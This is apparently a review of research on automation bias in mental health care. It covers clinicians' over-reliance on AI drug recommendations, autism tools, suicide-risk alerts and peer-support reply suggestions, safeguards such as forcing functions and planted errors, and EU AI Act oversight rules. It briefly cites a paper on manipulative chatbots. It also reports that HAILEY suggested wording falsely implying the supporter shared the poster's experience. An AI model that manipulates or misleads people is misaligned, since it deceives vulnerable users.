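To score the answers, five academic experts on psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Each drug received the experts' most common rating, and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose. Fair choices earned half a point, so an average score of 0.357 doesn't mean that clinicians chose a best drug 36% of the time.

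| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Good recommendation | 0.384 |
| Bad recommendation | 0.299 |
| Bad recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Bad recommendation, with a statement that it used the patient's diagnostic codes | 0.311 |
| Bad recommendation, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Bad recommendation, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

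Across all 12 cases with advice, clinicians averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

The lack of overall benefit depends on how often the researchers made the tool give bad advice. Good advice raised the average by 0.027, which was not statistically significant, and bad advice lowered it by 0.058. The formula used earlier for the eardrum and X-ray experiments gives a break-even error rate of about 32%, and this tool was wrong in 33% of cases. If clinicians had reacted the same way to a tool that was wrong in 10% of cases, they would have averaged about 0.376. Even a perfect tool would have brought them only to 0.384, because they took so little of its good advice.

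Clinicians shown a good recommendation can have chosen the recommended drug at most 38% of the time, because choosing it more often would have raised their average above what it was. Over the eight good recommendations, the average clinician scored about 4.9 points less than someone who copied them all would have. The four bad recommendations lowered the average score by about 0.2 points compared with working unaided. By the experts' standard, rejecting good advice was a far larger problem than accepting bad advice. That standard is open to dispute, though, because all five experts worked in the north-eastern United States and as few as three of them could settle a drug's rating. A psychiatrist who rejected a drug rated "best" may have had a sensible reason.

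Some participants may also have answered carelessly. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% of those who were not familiar with it at all. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that familiarity made people less willing to use the advice. But 5% is close to the rate expected from picking at random among 24 drugs, about 4%, and greater familiarity also went with lower scores, more confidence and, oddly, higher ratings of how helpful the recommendations were. If some participants did rush through the survey for its $20 gift card, the real effects of both good and bad advice are larger than the measured averages.

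Clinicians scored lowest when bad advice came with facts from the patient's history that supposedly explained it. This was the only kind of explanation with which they did significantly worse than they did unaided. However, the researchers found no significant difference between the four versions of bad advice, so it is unclear whether these facts made the advice more persuasive. Stronger evidence that supporting material can mislead comes from general medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had first answered correctly resisted 92% of wrong advice without a supporting citation, but only 35% of wrong advice with one.

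The experiment cannot show whether complacency grows with experience, because the researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model to stop clinicians from forming a general view of the tool's accuracy. The drop from 0.357 to 0.299 therefore measures the effect of a single piece of bad advice from an unknown source. A psychiatrist who had found one tool reliable over a year of use might follow more of its advice, both good and bad.

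### Recognising autism in a child's records

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested a tool that reads a child's records, underlines sentences that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, and suggests whether the child meets them. The 21 participants were doctors and trainees who might see children with possible autism, and 11 of the participants had completed their medical training. Each participant reviewed four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. The researchers compared these decisions with an expert's diagnosis.

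| Participants | Correct without the tool | Correct when the tool was right | Correct when the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 |
| Training completed | 15 of 22 (68%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Everyone | 28 of 42 (67%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Overall, participants made the correct decision 57% of the time with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between 62.5% and 40% resembles the results of the mammography experiment, but it was not statistically significant either. The gap also does not show that correct suggestions helped, since participants did about as well without the tool as when it was right.

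Trainees made the wrong decision all four times the tool was wrong, while trained doctors did slightly better with wrong suggestions than with right ones. The researchers found a significant interaction between training and the tool's correctness (p = .031), and concluded that trainees relied on the tool too much while experienced doctors were sceptical, sometimes excessively. This explanation is plausible and fits the medical studies in which expertise gave some protection. But the evidence for it is only ten decisions about two children. The analysis also treated every decision as independent, although each participant made two with the tool, so the p-value may be too low.

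One of those two children shows how hard it is to attribute an error to the tool. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the records saying that the child, whom they called River, had autism. The tool suggested otherwise, and four of the six participants who saw its suggestion agreed with it. But three of the six who read the same records without the tool also got River wrong, so the four errors are not clear evidence of automation bias. Doctors can evidently overlook or discount a plain statement in a long record even when they don't use the tool.

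Participants were more confident with the tool than without it, averaging 1.33 and 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 2. The preprint calls this difference significant, but the p-value was .058, just above the usual threshold of .05. Participants' confidence was about the same whether the tool was right (1.31) or wrong (1.40). Jacobs and colleagues also found that bad advice lowered psychiatrists' scores without noticeably lowering their confidence. A clinic would therefore learn little about whether its staff were following bad suggestions by asking how confident they were.

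### Alerts about suicide risk

A risk score can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of showing a high suicide risk score in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics routinely asked patients about suicide.

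When a patient checked in, software used their records to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was at least 2%, the system randomly assigned the visit to one of two alerts. One was a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician. The other was a passive label in the patient's summary panel, which opened the same window when the clinician moved the pointer over it.

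| Response | Pop-up (289 visits) | Passive label (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Interrupting people clearly works better than hoping they will notice. But when clinicians responded to the pop-up by deciding to do an assessment, they recorded one only about half the time. Some may have asked the patient without writing anything down, and others may have chosen an option just to close the window. Counting clicks would therefore give a figure nearly twice as high as counting the assessments recorded in the notes.

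The passive label may have been worse than no label. In the same clinics a year earlier, without any alert, clinicians recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. Because the system assigned each visit separately, the same clinician could get a pop-up for one patient and only a label for the next, and may have taken the absence of a pop-up as reassurance. That would be an omission error caused by the design of the trial. This explanation is only a guess, because the comparison between the two years wasn't randomized, and the researchers counted the earlier assessments by searching for key phrases instead of reading every record.

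Pop-ups are known to cause alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts as they accumulate, especially when most seem false. The student pilots reacted similarly when their aid kept giving false alarms. A clinician can ignore a tool's alerts and still rely too much on the absence of an alert, in which case the tool does almost nothing except reassure the clinician about patients it has not flagged.

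Walsh and colleagues discuss alert fatigue but did not measure it. The 71 clinicians saw about four pop-ups each on average over six months, which is probably too few to cause fatigue. The 42% response rate therefore applies to a new and rare alert, and a service that showed several a day should expect a lower rate.

The software's track record would also give clinicians reason to stop responding to its alerts. The 561 flagged patients had an average estimated risk of just over 3%, so about 19 of them would have attempted suicide within 30 days if the estimates were accurate. Their records showed no attempts and no episodes of suicidal thoughts after these visits. Some may have gone unrecorded, but the software probably overestimated the risk in these clinics, and a clinician who dismissed every alert would have seen no bad consequences. An alert can still be worthwhile if it starts a conversation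 that would not otherwise happen, but this trial was too small to show whether those conversations prevent suicide attempts.

The trial didn't examine the patients the software left unflagged. The software flagged only 8% of 7,732 visits, which kept the burden on clinicians low. But if clinicians came to assume that unflagged patients were safe, they might ask fewer of them about suicide than before. Testing this would require comparing assessments of unflagged patients before and after clinicians began using the software.

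Chatbots could produce far more alerts than a neurology clinic does. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a chatbot whose alerts went to clinicians, 172 of 650 users triggered 284 alerts in 30 days. Most came from a questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts, and 50 came from what users wrote in conversation. Clinicians first tried to reach the user a median of seven minutes after an alert, based on the alerts for which the researchers could calculate the delay. They recorded a successful contact for 98 alerts. At the same rate, a service with 50,000 users would get more than 700 alerts a day. Because the study lasted only a month, its quick responses are weak evidence of how staff would handle that many alerts for years.

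### Suggested replies for peer supporters

People can more easily use part of a suggestion about wording than part of a risk score or a drug recommendation. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations*, tested wording suggestions with 300 users of TalkLife, a website where people in distress get replies from other users. Each participant wrote replies to ten real posts, outside the website so that no one in distress would receive them. The researchers gave everyone brief training in empathy, then gave 139 randomly chosen participants access to an AI called HAILEY.

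Participants who wanted help clicked a prompt, and HAILEY suggested sentences to add or replace. In a reply to someone whose job was getting more stressful, it might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" Participants could accept a suggestion with one click, reword it or ignore it.

A computer model scored the replies for empathy on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants with HAILEY averaged 1.77 and those without it 1.48, an increase of about 20% from a low starting point. The same research group built the scoring model and trained HAILEY to make replies more empathic, so the score may have favoured HAILEY's style. Other TalkLife users compared the replies themselves, preferring those written with HAILEY 47% of the time and those written without it 37% of the time. Their preferences are better evidence that people notice an improvement, and suggest that it is modest.

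The gain was 39% among participants who said they found the replies hard to write, compared with 12% among everyone else. However, the researchers asked about difficulty only after participants had finished. Having help may have changed who reported difficulty, so the two groups may not have been comparable.

Sharma and colleagues report that participants did not become overly reliant on the AI. Of the 116 participants (out of 139) whose use of it they could classify, only three asked for help with every post and always used the suggestions, while 26 never asked. Most people were therefore selective, but these figures don't show whether they selected well, since someone who uses half of the suggestions may be accepting the bad half. To test this, the researchers would have had to include suggestions they knew to be harmful and count how many people used them.

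Participants flagged 2.9% of the 1,939 sets of feedback they requested, mostly as irrelevant. Some complained that HAILEY's suggestions repeatedly implied they had been through the same experience as the person they were writing to. A supporter who accepted such a suggestion without checking it could have falsely claimed to have been divorced or bereaved. The study does not report how many such sentences participants accepted.

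Sharma and colleagues also did not test whether supporters came to depend on the AI. The average participant finished in about 20 minutes, and the researchers never took the suggestions away to see how well people wrote without them. About 70% felt more confident afterwards, but the two diagnostic experiments showed that confidence is a poor substitute for a test. The researchers had also removed posts about suicide and self-harm, so the results don't apply to crisis lines, where a bad suggestion could do the most damage.

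### Language models for therapists and counsellors

HAILEY used a small language model that predates current chatbots. A newer model would probably write better suggestions, and its mistakes might be harder to spot because they would be as well written as the rest. Recent experiments have tested newer models for training counsellors and producing drafts, but none appears to be a randomised trial in which a model advised therapists or crisis counsellors about real clients during their work.

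In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), 94 novice counsellors practised with patients simulated by a language model, and a randomly chosen group also received feedback from an AI. Empathy declined among those who only practised, but not among those who also received feedback. The simulated patients may have caused the decline. They reacted sceptically when counsellors offered suggestions too readily, and counsellors learned to offer fewer, but the patients did not respond differently to empathy. Trainees can therefore pick up bad habits from a tool without ever accepting bad advice from it. A supervisor who later saw them only with real clients might not know that the tool had caused these habits.

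*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot concerning drafts for internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists spend much of their time reading what patients write and replying to it. Clinicians rated text without knowing whether a language model had written it. Such ratings can show whether drafts are good enough to use, but they are less informative about supervision, because a clinician whose only job is to judge a text reads it more carefully than a therapist who has many more to approve.

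### The lack of long-term evidence

Testing the transition claim directly in mental health care would require following clinicians for months while their tool became more reliable, and no published study appears to have done this. Jacobs and colleagues deliberately prevented clinicians from getting to know a tool, and participants in the autism study each used theirs for only two cases. The suicide alert trial lasted six months, but its software stayed the same and the researchers did not report whether clinicians responded less over time.

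Van Zyl tries to fill the gap with research on the general public. In one experiment, people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or from memory. Those who used the model showed the weakest connections between brain regions while writing, and wrote worse when they later had to write without it. Van Zyl goes too far in taking this as evidence of lasting changes in how people think. A brain would be expected to work less hard when software does part of the job, and a poor essay straight after losing an assistant need not mean a permanent loss. Van Zyl also cites a study of 666 people in which more frequent AI users did worse on critical thinking, but people who dislike demanding mental work may use AI more.

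The commentary's more specific concern is that interns who always see the software's suggestion first may never learn to diagnose, a skill that psychologists trained before AI already have and could lose. A study of experienced staff would not detect this problem. Bainbridge similarly feared that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators.

A larger trial of suicide-risk software could provide some of the missing evidence. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a plan to compare a risk model with usual care for behavioural health patients in three large US health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, sites start using the software at different times, in random order. On any given date, some clinicians will have used it for longer than others, and researchers could check whether those clinicians respond to fewer alerts.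 They would still need to test a second version of the software to learn how improving it affects clinicians' attention.

A study of improving tools would also have to be large, because good tools make few errors for people to miss. Suppose 20 therapists each review 30 drafted messages a week. To estimate the share of errors they miss to within about ten percentage points, researchers need roughly 100 errors. If the tool makes an error in 4% of its drafts, the therapists will review enough drafts (2,500) in about a month. If an improved version makes an error in 0.5%, they will need nearly eight months to review 20,000 drafts, and someone else must recheck every draft to find the errors. The developer may well have replaced the tool by then.

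## Tests of ways to keep people checking

Researchers have tested several safeguards, mostly on students and online volunteers. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that most tests of prompts meant to make people think covered only a single session. Such a test can show that a measure works while it is new, but not whether staff still respond to it after a year. Services that already use advisory tools have to choose safeguards without a long-term study that would show this.

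### Warnings and practice with failures

The simplest measure is to warn people that the tool makes mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people also need to experience the mistakes. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

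In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice it before the system reached a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups were small (roughly eight students in ten and two in eleven), but the difference was statistically significant. At the next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because the warned students had now experienced a failure too. Training can let people experience an imperfect tool's first failure where nobody gets hurt.

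The training helped only with the kind of failure it included. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and the groups barely differed. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. Counsellors learning to use suicide-risk software would therefore need practice with both false flags and dangerous messages that the software failed to flag.

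Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger test with 88 students and a similar simulation. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 20.4% of the students who had never seen it fail followed the diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. After a failure, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust in the aid. Even then they kept checking nearly all the relevant readings, though the session lasted two hours at most.

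The results do not support the idea that complacency grows with every success. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed its wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. Only eleven students in the whole experiment made this error, so the comparison is weak.

Five of those eleven students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but four of the five could not correctly recall what the readings had shown. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A clinic that required therapists to open the transcript before signing a note would have the same problem, because a therapist can open a transcript without taking in what it says.

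In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians in simulations where the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. The main drawback is the time it takes to write realistic cases and work through them, and the service would have to write new cases when an update changed the tool's errors.

### Judging first and forced pauses

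A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "forcing" designs, meant to keep people checking an AI's suggestions, with 199 online participants. Participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide for themselves first, click a button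 to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it, depending on the design.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people without AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but by only one point overall, it must have fallen by about five points on the rest. By this rough estimate, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. With a tool that is wrong in 4% of cases, forcing would lower accuracy by about four points.

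The estimate is uncertain because the fall of five points could be due to chance. It also gives all errors equal weight, although a service could reasonably accept several needless changes to a risk summary to catch one missed suicide plan. But a manager who adds a pause to every case should expect to lose some of the tool's benefit as well as staff time.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also performed best on the meals with wrong advice when using the designs they liked and trusted least. A service that chose its software by staff preference might therefore choose the version whose errors staff are most likely to miss.

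Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and others. Their figures only partly support this conclusion. When the AI was wrong, the share of people choosing the right ingredient to replace rose from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy demanding thought and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed more clearly on the harder task of also finding the best replacement.

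Wrong advice can mislead people even about cases they have already judged. In the eardrum experiment, it misled many participants although they had already judged every photograph unaided. They may have forgotten their first answers by then. Keeping the first judgement on the screen beside the tool's would at least make any disagreement visible.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, mentions a psychiatry study of decisions about the risk of violence (n = 373) in which three forcing measures failed. This secondhand account is too brief to explain why they failed, but it is a reason to test forcing measures in a clinic before relying on them.

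Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest measures only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would avoid most of the drawbacks if the service can identify those cases.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explanations can make a tool's wrong answers more convincing, even though developers often add them so that users can see when its reasoning is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians likewise scored lowest when bad advice came with facts from the patient's history.

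Explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes experiments in which an AI suggested routes through mazes and explained them with either turn-by-turn directions or a simpler highlighted path. When the maze was hard and the explanation was simple, people relied less on wrong suggestions. Explanations made no difference when the maze and the explanation were both hard or both easy. This fits the view that people check when the benefit is worth the effort, since following a highlighted path through a hard maze takes much less work than solving the maze.

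*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested giving people only part of an explanation, to make them work out the rest. One study asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network, and another asked 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The apparent conflict with Kim's result may come from the tasks. People can check a path by adding up a few numbers, but a fluent argument for a factual claim may contain nothing they can check.

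Sources help for the same reason, if people check them. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. Yet the physicians described earlier resisted wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation. A citation may reassure a busy reader who does not open it. A link to the exact sentence is better than a link to a forty-page guideline, because the reader can check it in seconds.

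Errors also have to be easy to correct once people find them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when the correction took extra effort. Some clinical software might ask clinicians for a written reason when they change an AI draft but let them accept it with one click. A manager might add this step to keep better records, but it would discourage the corrections that the review is supposed to produce.

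### Planted errors

Airports estimate how many dangerous items their baggage screeners miss by using software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The software then tells the screener whether they found the item, giving them feedback they would rarely get from real threats.

Planted items also make threats less rare. If a tool makes a serious error in 1% of its drafts and the service plants errors in another 2%, a reviewer encounters errors three times as often. This could counteract the false confidence reviewers get from never learning about the errors they missed. The feedback may help too, as it seemed to in the coding-agent experiment. But people who expect more errors may also change more correct sentences.

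The false image in an airport scan disappears when the screener moves on to the next bag, but a planted sentence such as "client denies any suicidal thoughts" could enter a clinical record if the reviewer misses it. The software would have to remove the sentence before anyone could act on it, and if it failed, the test itself would have put the client at risk. Staff might also lose trust in the tool, as Bainbridge feared.

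A service can avoid the risk by planting errors only in practice cases based on simulated sessions. But staff will know that these are practice and will probably check more carefully than usual, so the service will underestimate its real miss rate. The service could instead plant harmless errors in real drafts, such as wrong appointment times, but this would measure how well therapists notice those errors, which may have little to do with how well they notice a missing remark about suicide.

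### Returning the task to the person

In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of Bainbridge's proposal for regular manual control, using a flight simulation in which software monitored the engines. Partway through, some participants took over the monitoring for ten minutes. When the software resumed, these participants caught more of its failures than before and more than participants who had never taken over. The experiment did not show whether the benefit would last for weeks, or whether ten minutes would be enough for someone who had not done the task by hand for a year.

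Having people handle whole cases without the AI might also prevent the kind of decline in skill suspected among the Polish endoscopists, but no trial has yet shown that it does.

The drawback of having people do some cases alone is that they lose the AI's help on those cases. If an AI raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, as in the eardrum experiment, doctors who worked without it on one case in ten would be about one point less accurate overall, but 11 points less accurate for the patients whose cases they did alone. A doctor could avoid most of this loss, and still get practice and feedback, by recording an independent judgement and then looking at the AI's answer before deciding on treatment.

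### Attention monitoring

Carmakers use steering sensors or cameras to detect when a driver stops supervising. An eye-tracking camera is harder to fool than the steering sensor in Teslas, which drivers learned to trick by nudging the wheel.

Gaze is a useful measure in a car because a driver who is not looking at the road cannot see a hazard on it. But a therapist reviewing a draft may look at every line while thinking about the next client. The students who opened all the right readings and could not recall them would probably have passed a gaze check. Software that treated inactivity as inattention would have flagged the better reviewers in the coding-agent experiment.

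Desk software can detect some reviews that were too fast to be real, such as five seconds spent on a 600-word summary. But if staff learn that the software flags anything under a minute, some will leave the window open for a minute before signing. Monitoring also burdens staff, who may reasonably object to a camera that records them while they read about their clients.

### Questions and evidence instead of a verdict

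A tool can also support a decision without recommending one, as some of the aids in the military simulation did.

Two of the experiments that *AI Watchdog* cites tested other forms of this idea. Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people judged more accurately whether arguments were logical when an AI turned its explanations into questions than when it explained the answer. In a study of nutrition decisions by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), people who got a recommendation with an explanation made better choices than people without help but learned nothing, even if they had chosen for themselves first. People who got only the explanation made better choices and also learned. This study is the most direct evidence here that a tool's design can help people build skill while using it, although learning about food in one session is much easier than learning to assess suicide risk.

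Working from evidence takes longer than accepting a verdict. When the tool is more accurate than its user, withholding its answer may also increase errors. The user still depends on the tool to select the evidence. A counsellor who sees five reassuring quotations but not the worrying one may reach the wrong conclusion, and hold it with great confidence because it feels like their own.

### Uncertainty, refusals and handovers

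A tool can flag the cases that need attention. Among other designs, Buçinca and colleagues tested one that added the AI's confidence, as a percentage, to its explanation whenever the AI was uncertain. People did not do significantly better with this addition than with the explanation alone, though only a few dozen people used each design.

Plain wording may work better than a percentage. In a 2024 experiment, Kim and other colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included wording such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and answered more accurately themselves. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The first-person wording seemed to reduce reliance on wrong answers, but did not eliminate it.

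Such wording is useful only if the tool expresses less certainty when it is more likely to be wrong. In an invented example, a tool drafts 1,000 notes, 40 of which contain an error, and marks 100 notes as uncertain. Therapists catch 80% of the errors in marked notes and 20% of those in unmarked notes. Without marks, they would check every note equally and catch 40% of all the errors.

| Marks on the notes | Errors in marked notes | Errors in unmarked notes | Undetected errors |
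|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 24 |
| Informative | 30 | 10 | 14 |
| No better than random | 4 | 36 | about 30 |

Informative marks reduce undetected errors from 24 to 14, but random marks increase them to about 30, because therapists check the 900 unmarked notes less carefully. A service should therefore test the marks on its own cases before showing them to staff. The test has to include unmarked notes, since reviewing only the marked ones would miss any error the tool was confident about.

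A statement of what the tool has not checked is more specific than a confidence figure. A therapist who reads "The recording was unclear from minute 31 to minute 34" knows where to use their memory. This resembles the experiment in which people caught more failures after learning when the automation was likely to fail. A general disclaimer at the foot of every note doesn't identify anything to check, and therapists will probably stop reading it.

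The tool should give no answer in some cases, because missing advice does less damage than a wrong diagnosis. As a rough rule, it should withhold an answer when its chance of being wrong in that case exceeds the break-even error rate, which was 50% for the eardrum photographs and about 32% for the antidepressants. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the threshold should be lower. The tool also has to show clearly that it has given no answer, because a blank field for suicide risk can look like a finding of no risk.

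Sometimes the tool should pass the whole case to a person. Gaube and colleagues point out that a handover is safe only if the person taking over understands the situation well enough. A clinician who takes over from a chatbot in a crisis needs the client's last messages as well as the chatbot's summary, because the summary may contain the same misunderstanding that led to the crisis. The handover must also reach someone who is available. Promising a client help from a clinician when the request goes to an inbox nobody reads until Monday could do more harm than simply telling the client to call a crisis line.

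### Example: a risk summary after a therapy session

Suppose a tool records therapy sessions, with the clients' consent, and drafts a half-page summary of suicide risk after each one. The summary covers suicidal thoughts, plans, access to means and reasons for living, and ends with an overall rating. The therapist has ten minutes before the next client. The most dangerous errors are omitting a worrying remark and recording a denial the client never made.

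The therapist could write a rating and one sentence of reasons before the tool's draft appears. This takes about a minute and preserves an independent judgement. If the two ratings differ, the software would show both and prompt the therapist to resolve the difference. Keeping either rating should take the same amount of work, so that the therapist doesn't accept the tool's version just to save effort.

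Each statement in the draft would link to the few seconds of recording that support it, so the therapist could check "denies having a plan" by listening to the client's answer. Links cannot reveal omissions, so the tool would also list every passage that might concern death, self-harm or hopelessness, including those it left out of the summary. A simple search could produce part of this list independently of the language model. It would miss indirect remarks, but not necessarily the same ones the model misses. The draft would also show which questions nobody asked during the session, without recording them as denials.

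For one session in ten, the therapist would write the whole summary before seeing the draft. New staff would practise on simulated sessions whose drafts contain both omissions and false statements. Eye tracking would add little, and a forced wait would waste time that the therapist could use to listen to the linked passages. Together, these steps might take longer than the ten minutes available, and the service would then have to schedule fewer clients or use a shorter draft.

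To find out whether the therapists catch the tool's errors, the service needs a sample of errors. If therapists miss about half, which is the hardest case to estimate precisely, the number of errors required for a 95% margin of w is roughly

n = 0.96 ÷ w².

A margin of ten percentage points (w = 0.1) requires a sample of 96 errors (n = 96). The service could plant these errors, or have a second clinician compare recordings with drafts and signed summaries until they find 96 real ones.

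| Margin around the miss rate | Errors needed | Sessions to audit if 5% of drafts have a serious error | Sessions to audit if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 480 | 2,400 |
| 15 points | 43 | 860 | 4,300 |
| 10 points | 96 | 1,920 | 9,600 |

A service with ten therapists who each see 20 clients a week would take nearly ten weeks to hold 1,920 sessions. Auditing them at half an hour each would take a second clinician 960 hours. Planting 96 errors would take far less work, at about one per therapist every two or three weeks for six months. But if the therapists missed half of them, the software would have to keep 48 false statements out of clients' records. Simulated sessions are safer, and the service could audit fewer real sessions to check whether the simulated results are too optimistic.

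The service would learn little about individual therapists from either method. Someone who missed three of ten planted errors could have a true miss rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the service should not use such scores to discipline or reward staff.

If the service lacks the resources to estimate the miss rate, it can still estimate how often errors reach the record. Suppose a second clinician audits 300 randomly chosen signed summaries, which takes about 150 hours, and finds no serious errors. The service can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its summaries contain a serious error that such an audit would find. If the clinician finds serious errors in six summaries, the best estimate is 2%, with a range of roughly 1% to 4%. The clinician will overlook some errors too, so another auditor should recheck part of the sample without seeing the clinician's results.

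## Rules that require a human reviewer

The European Union's AI Act and the Illinois law on AI in therapy both rely on a qualified person who reviews a tool's output or can overrule it. Neither law sets a standard for how well that person must do the job, or requires a service to audit its signed summaries or estimate how many errors its staff miss. The experiments give reason to doubt that people will do the job well without help, since many participants followed wrong advice even when they knew the tool could fail.

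### What the EU AI Act asks of the reviewer

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a counselling service buys suicide-risk software, the software company is the provider and the service is the deployer.

The current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision, as most advisory tools do.

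A provider might try to meet this duty with a paragraph in the manual, but awareness is a weak safeguard. In Bahner's experiment, a warning alone worked much less well than practice with the aid's failures. Article 14 does not mention such practice. A strict regulator could still argue that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system if tests show that they miss most of its errors. That interpretation is untried because the duty does not apply yet.

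The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act sets no such procedure for checking a suicide-risk score.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the article sets no maximum caseload or minimum review time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk, but they will seldom find such a reason if they never count missed errors.

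*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The division matters because each controls different causes of automation bias. The software company that provides a tool decides whether a counsellor can change a score with one click, while the service that deploys it decides how long the counsellor has to consider the score. A warning from the company does little for a counsellor who has only two minutes. Services may also prepare badly for their own responsibilities. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes organisations that point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume that this is enough.

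### Which mental health tools are high-risk, and when the duties begin

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in an annex to the EU AI Act.

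Suicide-risk scores and treatment recommendations would mostly qualify as medical devices. EU device law generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) counts AI devices in those classes as high-risk. Tandem Health, a vendor of clinical AI, also expects tools for suicide risk, triage and diagnostic support to qualify.

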